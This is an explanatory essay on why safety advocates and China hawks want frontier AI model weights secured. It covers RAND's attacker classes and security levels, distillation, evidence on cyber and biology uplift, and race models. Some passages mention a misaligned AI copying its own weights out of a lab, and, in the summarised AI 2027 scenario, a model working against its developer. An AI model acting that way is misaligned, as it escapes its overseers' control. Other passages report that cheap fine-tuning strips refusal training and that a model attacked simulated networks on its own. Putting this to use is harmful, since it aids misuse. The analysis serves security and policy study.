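# Why AI safety advocates and China hawks both want frontier model weights secured, and where their reasons part

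## What model weights are, how they can be lost, and who wants them protected

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. They encode almost all of the model's abilities, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models to themselves and let customers use the models only through a service. Two groups in American politics want the companies to guard the weights better. Safety advocates worry above all about catastrophic misuse of AI, or about people losing control of it. China hawks treat competition with the Chinese government as the main test of US technology policy. The two groups often ask for the same security measures, and a politician can speak for both.

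On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. As Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access the companies' weights, and for a description of their defences. He warned that a hostile non-state actor who stole an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could instantly end the American lead in AI.

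The two halves of that sentence describe different thieves and different victims. A company that kept out every criminal gang but lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service would have addressed Khanna's first worry but not his second.

### What a stolen file gives the thief

Before training, a model is an empty structure called the architecture. Training runs enormous amounts of text through that structure and adjusts the numbers inside it until the model predicts well. The structure is a small piece of information that many engineers know, but finding the right numbers is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, estimates that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computing). The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4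 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Someone who copies the weights skips all of that, unlike a spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine and still has to build it. According to Nevo and colleagues, the thief would still need only the architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. They put the price of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Three words make about four tokens, so a million words would cost under seven dollars. These are 2024 estimates for the models of that time, and prices have changed since, but the gap between tens of millions of dollars and a few dollars explains most of the interest in the weights.

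A developer cannot recover a stolen copy of its model's weights. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse, suspend accounts or withdraw the model only because every request passes through its own servers. It loses these controls over a stolen copy, which runs elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, warns that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models. Thieves would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push a company towards caution. Anyone who holds a copy can also share it with others and keep their own.

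The weights of frontier models (models at or near the highest capability reached so far) are easier to defend because the files are large. They run to terabytes, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. If the file is two terabytes and hardware caps the only outgoing link at one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days of unbroken transmission, during which somebody may notice. The size of the weights is also why Nevo and colleagues chose to focus on protecting them rather than the architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

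### Four ways a developer's advantage can leak away

Theft of the weights is only one way an outsider can gain a developer's capabilities. In public debate, people often call all the ways "stealing", though they require quite different defences.

Distillation produces a new model with some of an existing model's ability, without taking the original weights. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defined it as prompting one AI model to produce outputs that then serve as training data for another. Anyone with an account can attempt it. Securing the weights does little to prevent it, because it works through the service that the company sells. Limits on how much one customer may query can help, and RAND's study includes them among its weight-security measures because it counts distillation as a way to mimic a model's weights. Distillation also accounts for most of the reported cases so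 far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all described campaigns against their services, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleges that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the value of such a method with that of a weight file. Almost anyone with hardware can use a weight file immediately, while a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it. That person, however, can apply the method to every model they build afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained the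 technique before its inventors published it would not have had a model to run, but his employer could have used the technique to improve every language model it trained from then on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improved between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. A country short of chips therefore has good reason to want the methods. They are also much harder to guard than weights, since they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to slip out in conversation. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

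Finally, a developer can choose to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Nevo and colleagues point out that once a model's weights are public, guarding any particular copy has no value. They argue that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. For a safety advocate who worries about terrorists, release and theft can be equivalent, since a dangerous model is out of the developer's control in either case. Someone who worries about China may see a difference, because a company that publishes its weights at least gains users and influence.

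### RAND's five attackers and five levels of defence

Whether model weights are secure depends on the attacker, since protections that stop an amateur may barely delay an intelligence agency. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. They matched each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5. Most later work on the subject uses these labels. The table gives the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

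| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 can likely thwart such attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
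| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one employee with access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or a staff pass | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, state interception of communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
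| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them |

*Securing AI Model Weights* says that a defence at the lower levels will likely work, but for SL5, in the last cell, it says only that someone could claim this without being absurd. The experts it drew on agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5, where much of the evidence is secret.

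The steps between classes are uneven too. The budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC3 is an odd mixture of criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

The lower levels are mostly ordinary security practice. At SL1 a company uses multifactor authentication, logs who accesses sensitive files and relies on a reputable cloud provider. SL2 keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and brings in outside testers. It does not cover insiders, whom *Securing AI Model Weights* calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. Daily work starts to change at SL3. Few people may access the weights, those who do must use software that makes copying hard, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. At SL4 the company no longer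 relies on software alone. It isolates the storage and puts specialised hardware on every external connection to cap the rate at which data can leave. The 23 days mentioned above result from this cap.

Even a good SL4 defence can fail if it is attacked often enough. RAND's study estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a state aimed 100 of them at one company that stops 98 per cent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. No state would spend its whole year's effort on a single target, and real attempts are not independent. Still, a defence that thwarts "most" operations may not be enough for model weights, because a single theft cannot be undone.

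The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to specify what the top security level would require. Its main use case is a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. At that stage, much of a model's value would come from work inside the company rather than from sales to customers. That might make the weights easier to protect, because the model might not have to be online and available to the public all the time, as RAND's 2024 study assumes a commercial model must be. The standard is still under revision. The current version has no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned AI, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, although such a system could in principle try to copy its own weights out of the laboratory.

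### Where developers stand, and what anyone has taken

Public information about the companies' defences is patchy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. The report also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

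*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, quotes the list of attackers against whom Anthropic's "ASL-3" standard should make it highly protected. The list includes hacktivists, organised criminals, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but it includes state-sponsored programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover a state that designed a new attack specifically for Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged this in the policy and said it expected to need a higher standard later. The reviewers gave the company 10 per cent on one criterion, whether each risk threshold came with a measurable target for containment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the review's quotations describe its position in late 2025.

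A commitment is also weaker evidence than an inspection, and outsiders have seen few inspections. Khanna, a senior member of the China committee, was asking the companies for facts he evidently could not get elsewhere.

There is almost no public record of actual weight theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Some nine months later, Alper, writing about Khanna's letters, reported that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known, compared with many reports of distillation. The two accounts may differ because they count different things. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. They were referring to Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had offered it to approved researchers, and a model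 from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither leak looks like the work of a foreign intelligence service. Intruders have breached AI companies in other ways, and the international report mentions a breach of Microsoft's email systems, but reading a company's email is very different from stealing its weights.

The lack of reported thefts of frontier weights offers some reassurance about criminals and hobbyists. They tend to sell or publish what they take, and a stolen frontier model on a public forum would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about states, the thieves China hawks fear most. RAND researchers note that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become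 public.

There is some evidence that states are trying to steal model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. The AI experts among them consistently reported that foreign states were actively targeting American AI capabilities. Their reports don't establish that any theft succeeded, and they come without cases that a reader could check. The paper discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories.

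This literature also comes from a small circle of people. Sella Nevo is an author of the 2024 RAND study, the later one on algorithmic secrets and *AI Security Priorities*, and a co-founder of Irregular co-wrote the first and third. Agreement among the three should therefore not count as three independent findings. The threat is still real, since attackers of the kind in the table's OC4 row exist, have a clear motive, and have broken into places better defended than an AI company. But the argument for strong weight security rests mostly on the harm a theft would cause and on what states are capable of, and hardly at all on past thefts.

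### Who wants the weights protected

Politicians in both parties are concerned about theft. Five months before Khanna, the Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley put similar questions about Chinese espionage to nine companies, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). But people who want weights secured differ over what the answers are for, and they make three separate arguments for security.

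Safety advocates make two arguments for securing weights. The nonproliferation case, which most of them would recognise in the first half of Khanna's sentence, is that secure weights limit how many actors possess dangerous capabilities. The lead-time case, which Khanna's sentence leaves out, is that secure weights give the leading developer time for safety work and negotiation, because a rival cannot catch up overnight by copying a file. China hawks make the national-lead case, which is that secure weights keep the United States ahead of China.

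## Keeping dangerous capabilities from reckless and malicious actors

The nonproliferation case starts from the concern that a capable model can help a criminal or terrorist, for example to break into a computer network or work out how to make a weapon. The developer can limit this help only while it controls the model, so each new holder of the weights makes it more likely that someone will do great harm with the model, on purpose or through carelessness.

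### How a stolen model loses its safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the two have the same weights. Anthropic runs Fable 5 with extra classifiers, which are separate programs that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request, the service either blocks it or passes it to an older, weaker model. On cyber tasks Fable 5 therefore does about as well as the older model.

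A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, and could run it without the classifiers instead of having to defeat them. Anthropic warned at launch that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's cyber abilities to cause serious damage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The company released the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same way in September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

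Other safeguards are part of the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of new examples, can undo that training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments. One group reversed the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had released openly, for less than $200 of computing. Another needed only about a hundred examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Researchers have also stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service for customers, though a developer can withdraw such a service.

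Those experiments mostly used models that are now old, but there is little sign that developers have found sturdier safeguards since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

A thief needs more than the weights to use a stolen model. One contributor to the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing* guessed that someone with the weights but no code might need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years of work, depending on how many unpublished ideas went into the model. But the same discussion notes that a thief who can reach the weights can very likely take much of the code as well.

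### Safe to deploy and safe to steal

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, argues that it is much harder to make a dangerous model safe to have stolen than safe to deploy. A company can make such a model safe to deploy by training it to refuse, monitoring its use and restricting what it may do. A thief would want to undo all of these protections and would be able to. The only protections likely to survive are those the thief would not want to reverse, or could not. A thief would probably leave the model's alignment alone, because they would not want it to pursue its own aims against them. "Unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from the weights, might also survive if nobody could easily put the knowledge back.

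The state of the technology supports him. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers ways governments could stop dangerous AI development and grades how close each is to practical use. Its three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They gave their lowest grade, for ideas that lack even a working prototype, to models that resist fine-tuning and models that run only on particular hardware. Weight security got the middle grade, meaning it needs significant effort. These grades are preliminary estimates, but they suggest that guarding the weights is a more realistic plan than making them harmless. The Singapore document likewise lists reliable unlearning as something researchers still have to develop.

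Stein-Perlman also claimed, more boldly, that if the leading company can't keep critical models from careless actors, almost nothing else matters. Other safety advocates thought this went too far. Responsible developers might still control most of the world's computing power after a theft, and could use their own models to defend against the stolen copy, provided that attacking is not much easier than defending. A more pessimistic objection was that the companies at the frontier already take too many risks, so one more reckless holder would add little to the danger. Neither objection affects his comparison between the two kinds of safety, but the second limits what weight security can achieve, because security helps only to the extent that the present holder is more careful than the next one.

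The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of holders of a dangerous model. If each holder had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others, the annual risk would be 1 per cent with one holder and about 18 per cent with 20. These figures are invented, and real holders are not alike. A group that steals a model, or buys it from a thief, is probably more dangerous than a company chosen at random. A holder can also be dangerous without being malicious. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 against attempts to use it for building rival models, saying that other developers could create equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards.

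### What models can do for an attacker

This argument only matters if the models are dangerous, and the public evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

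A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company's models had this ability. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview on such tasks.

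AISI made the test easier than a real attack in some important ways. It started the model inside the network, whereas a real intruder would first have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own, but it could not tell from the test how the model would do against well-defended ones. This still gives the nonproliferation case some force, since plenty of small organisations have weak defences.

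Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The group was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic was then offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software project, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw.

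Sceptics also noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI attributes part of this to a mix-up between an early version of Mythos Preview and the stronger one that partners received. The lack of a catastrophe also offers little reassurance, because how customers use GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own service is poor evidence of how people would use a stolen copy.

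In biology, the best experiment found that language models helped novices much less than many experts expected. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. About half the participants could use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest could use only the internet.

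The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference is well within what chance would produce, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times (a large benefit). The group with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

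The trial resembled a theft in that the companies had switched off their safety classifiers for it, but a thief in late 2026 would get a far better model. The participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the second half. They struggled most with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and such errors may become rarer as models improve. Many participants also had little practice using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention.

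Newer test scores do not fill the gap, because a high score is weak evidence of what an untrained person can do at a laboratory bench. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions on which experts average 0.22, but models were already beating experts on biology tests in 2025, when the novices in the trial gained so little from them.

Anthropic's own judgement of Mythos 5 is more worrying, though it concerns a different kind of user. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, although it isn't certain the model qualifies. It judged that Mythos 5 falls short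 of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic's strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. All six teams had the model, so it seems to have made up for missing specialist knowledge, at least in planning. However, there were only six teams, and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory. When Anthropic had other teams plan a catastrophic attack, every plan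 still had critical gaps.

Differences in expertise help reconcile these findings. Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model, and the novices in the laboratory trial had very little. This evidence suggests that in 2026 a stolen model would help a state weapons programme or a wealthy group with trained scientists more than it would help a lone amateur. Anthropic also thinks a capable state that tried hard could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

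### How much computing power a small thief needs

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, doubts that a small group could do much with a stolen frontier model. He argued that such models need so much computing power that using one for dangerous purposes would take an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, which is hard to make in secret, though he was quite unsure how expensive dangerous use would be. The idea that scarce hardware limits misuse has also shaped policy. According to *Small models, big threats* (2026), many proposals for reducing AI risks work by monitoring or restricting access to computing power.

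Another participant replied that a would-be bioterrorist needs only a set of instructions. Extracting them from even a large model takes trivial computing power, and the bioterrorist no longer needs the model afterwards.

Published figures allow a rough check of both positions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens sent to Fable 5 and $50 per million tokens it writes. The heaviest user in the laboratory trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost at most $70 at those prices. The reply is too quick to suggest that one answer is enough, since participants with language models averaged 23 prompts a day and most still failed. But even eight weeks of continual advice is cheap, so a shortage of chips would not stop a bioterrorist, though the difficulty of the laboratory work might.

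Hacking takes more computing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its 32-step network, and that many would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at the same prices. Since 6 of 10 attempts succeeded, a completed attack would cost roughly $1,700 to $8,300 on average. These figures combine one model's prices with another model's results, so they only indicate the scale.

A thief can't run the model at Anthropic's prices. Anthropic spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers, whereas a thief has to load the entire model into the memory of their own chips before it can answer a single question. A two-terabyte model, the size used as an example earlier, would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and it would need some additional memory to run. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, the hardware would cost around a million dollars. That would deter an amateur but not a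 successful criminal gang, and it is far less than hundreds of millions.

So Habryka's objection fails for harms that need only a modest amount of good advice, or a single attack on a poorly defended network. It is much stronger where the harm grows with the number of copies running at once. Attacking thousands of organisations at the same time, watching a whole population or automating AI research would take a great deal of hardware. The models AISI tested kept making progress as it raised their token budgets, up to the limit of 100 million, so an attacker with more chips should also expect better results from each attempt. The thieves who can do the most with a stolen model are therefore those who already have large data centres, mostly states.

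Habryka had a second reason for worrying less about small thieves. He considers bioterrorism a far smaller danger than human extinction, and thinks that if AI kills everyone, it will be because an AI system set out to do so. A system capable of that would run on the world's largest computing clusters years before anyone could achieve the same with leaked weights and a few chips. A safety advocate who shares this view has little reason to fear small thieves, even if computing is cheap, but one who thinks a pandemic that kills millions is worth preventing in its own right has good reason to fear them. Estimates of hardware costs can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about which disasters should set priorities.

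A small group would also need a way to get the weights. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a list of reasons for stealing weights, Banerjee considers it very unlikely that weak attackers could break into a leading AI company, and says he would worry more about states even if they could. But a weak group could also get weights that someone else stole. Banerjee mentions thieves who sell a model on, though he has other states in mind as the buyers, and activists who publish one because they believe AI should be open. Once a model is published, groups that couldn't have stolen it themselves can download it.

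### Whose weights, and which models

This argument applies whatever the nationality of the thief or the victim. Barnett and colleagues warn about powerful weights reaching "malicious actors or the public", and they list weight security alongside limits on the open release of high-risk models. By this reasoning, a leak of a dangerous model from a laboratory in Hangzhou is as bad as one from San Francisco. A safety advocate should welcome better security at a Chinese developer, and might even want to help with it. They should also worry about an American company that obtains a dangerous model and runs it carelessly.

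The argument applies only to models that can give meaningful help with an attack, since the theft of a model below that threshold is mostly a commercial loss. Anthropic's system works roughly this way, listing controls against weight theft among the protections it applies to a model with CB-1 abilities. The risk depends on how much a stolen model adds to what its new holder could already get. Even a model well above the threshold may add little if similar ones are freely available, and Anthropic says it does not think the risk of a state gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities is higher than for other models on the market.

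As training methods improve, groups that cannot afford to build a given capability this year may be able to build it a few years later without stealing anything, so securing weights can only delay their access. AISI expects that access to currently controlled capabilities may spread, and it urges organisations to strengthen their defences in the meantime.

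## Securing weights so that developers can afford to slow down

Securing weights may only delay other people's access to a dangerous capability, but even a delay can give a developer time for safety work. A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to test a new model, or hold it back while researchers find out why it misbehaves. If a rival is close behind, the developer could lose its lead by stopping, so its managers have a strong reason to cut safety work short. Secure weights keep a rival from closing the gap with a single theft.

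People with different priorities make this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants democracies to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before China does. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He feared that in a tight race, each side would abandon caution out of fear of the other. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead over China, partly to allow more time to manage risks and partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But they are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

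The thefts that matter most here are of models that can do AI research. A rival that steals one catches up, as it would by copying an ordinary product, but it also does its own research faster from then on. Such models are coming into use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

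### What a theft costs the leader

In the same discussion where Habryka doubted that small thieves could do much with a stolen model, the LessWrong user tlevin illustrated the argument with a numerical example involving two rivals, X and Y, which could be companies or countries. X has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research tasks, and enough computing power to train a much better successor in four months at full speed. With the successor's help, X could train a superintelligent model in another four months. Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step would take Y 20 months.

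If Y steals X's weights, it can start on the first step immediately and finish both steps after 40 months. Without the weights, tlevin supposes, Y would first need 18 months to build a model as good as X's current one, so it would finish after 58 months. X needs only 8 months, so it should win easily in both cases. If X put half its computing power into safety work, it would take 16 months and still finish two years before Y, even if Y had stolen the weights. On average, then, the theft hardly affects how much X can slow down.

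The argument rests on X's worst case. Nobody has taken these steps before, and each side knows less about the other's progress than about its own. In tlevin's set-up, an insider estimates that a step will take X 2 to 8 months, while an outsider estimates 1 to 16. These are 80 per cent intervals, so the true figure should fall inside them four times out of five. For Y, which has a fifth of the computing power, the outsider's range becomes 5 to 80 months. X therefore has to plan for the possibility that Y will need only 5 months after the theft, while X itself may need 8.

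tlevin mistakenly uses five months as the low end for both steps combined, when it is the low end for just one. Two steps of five months each would take ten months.

The same mistake affects the case without a theft. Y's 18-month wait has an 80 per cent interval of 12 to 24 months, and tlevin adds the low end to the 5 months to give X at least 17 months. Counting both steps adds 10 months instead of 5, which raises the minimum to 22 months.

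The conclusion still holds after the correction. If X puts half its computing power into safety, it needs 16 months. After a theft it can count on only 5 months by tlevin's figures or 10 by the corrected ones, so in the bad case it would lose. With secure weights it can count on 17 or 22 months, which is one or six more than it needs.

Those margins are rough. Adding up the low ends is cautious, since each delay has only about a one-in-ten chance of being that short, and all of them are less likely to be short unless the same cause shortens them all. But X might also be slower than it expects. If each of its two steps took 8 months, it would need 16 months at full speed, and even 22 months would leave little room for safety work.

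tlevin thinks a government or company would plan around the bad case, because the people in charge would regard defeat by the other side as not much better than extinction. They would also have no reliable way to check a rival's promise to use half its computing power for safety. A leader who went by averages would see no need to hurry, with or without a theft. In this example, then, securing weights mostly provides reassurance, which matters most to a leader who is badly frightened.

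### The more equal the rivals, the more a theft matters

The result depends heavily on the assumed fivefold advantage in computing power, so the table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger advantage. Where a cell has two figures, the first counts the low end of one step, as tlevin did, and the second counts both steps. X still needs 8 months at full speed and 16 if it devotes half its computing power to safety.

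| X's computing power compared with Y's | Y's expected time after a theft | Y's expected time without one | Y's time in X's bad case, after a theft | Y's time in X's bad case, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 months | 34 months | 2 or 4 months | 14 or 16 months |
| 5 times | 40 months | 58 months | 5 or 10 months | 17 or 22 months |
| 16 times | 128 months | 146 months | 16 or 32 months | 28 or 44 months |

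X has only twice Y's computing power, so after a theft it cannot spend half of that power on safety without letting Y catch up, even if everything goes as expected. If the weights were secure, X would have 18 months to spare. In the bad case, X loses after a theft even at full speed. Securing the weights lets X win that case at full speed, but leaves no margin for slowing to half speed.

With 16 times as much computing power as Y, X could put half of it into safety after a theft and not fall behind in the bad case. Weight security then adds little to how long X can slow down. Every row uses the same 18-month wait, but Y would probably need longer to match X's present model with so little hardware, which would make X even safer. Habryka suspects that computing power will matter more than weights in a real race, and tlevin accepts that theft matters less if the last steps need a lot of computing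 power.

Which row is closest to the real world depends on whether the race is between countries or companies. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought. Those are national totals, but American computing power is divided among several competing companies. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. A theft matters at that ratio, which would be smaller if China pooled its chips and the American companies did not.

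Extra computing power also speeds up research less than tlevin assumes. Parrack estimates that, at equal capability, 3.5 times the computing power might make research only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot do all of the work in parallel. If speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, as this estimate suggests, Y in tlevin's example needs about 18 months after the theft instead of 40. Slowing down also delays X less, since giving up half its computing power stretches its 8 months to only about 11. X would still expect to win, but by about 7 months instead of 24.

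### Strong security has to come before the theft

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the same discussion that what matters is when extreme security arrives, not whether it does. In his example, a company with weak defences builds a model for commercial reasons and finds that it makes AI research ten times as fast. China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the company, so later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster too and the United States has to race to stay ahead. If the same defences had been ready earlier, he argued, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

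Greenblatt doubted that a company caught unprepared would pause while it installed the defences, especially if progress was fast. He also thought such a pause might come too early, because the best time to stop is when a developer already has a model that can help with safety research. A company that stops before then to improve its security uses up time it will want later.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story at length, in a fictional scenario meant as a best guess at one of many possible futures. In mid-2026, China's leading developer, "DeepCent", is about six months behind the American company "OpenBrain". Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one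 and risk being unable to steal it.

They wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its methods. The president has just added security requirements to the company's contract with the Department of Defense, but too late to prevent the theft. He then sends military and intelligence staff to guard the company and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

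By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain but moving at half its pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to shelve it and build a more transparent system. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the February theft has left DeepCent close enough to take the lead if OpenBrain stops alone.

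The scenario does not show that secure weights would have prevented this, because a spy also passes OpenBrain's methods to Beijing, and China moves nearly all of its AI computing power into a single project. The two-month gap also does not determine what OpenBrain does, since it slows down in one of the scenario's two endings, which start from roughly the same premises.

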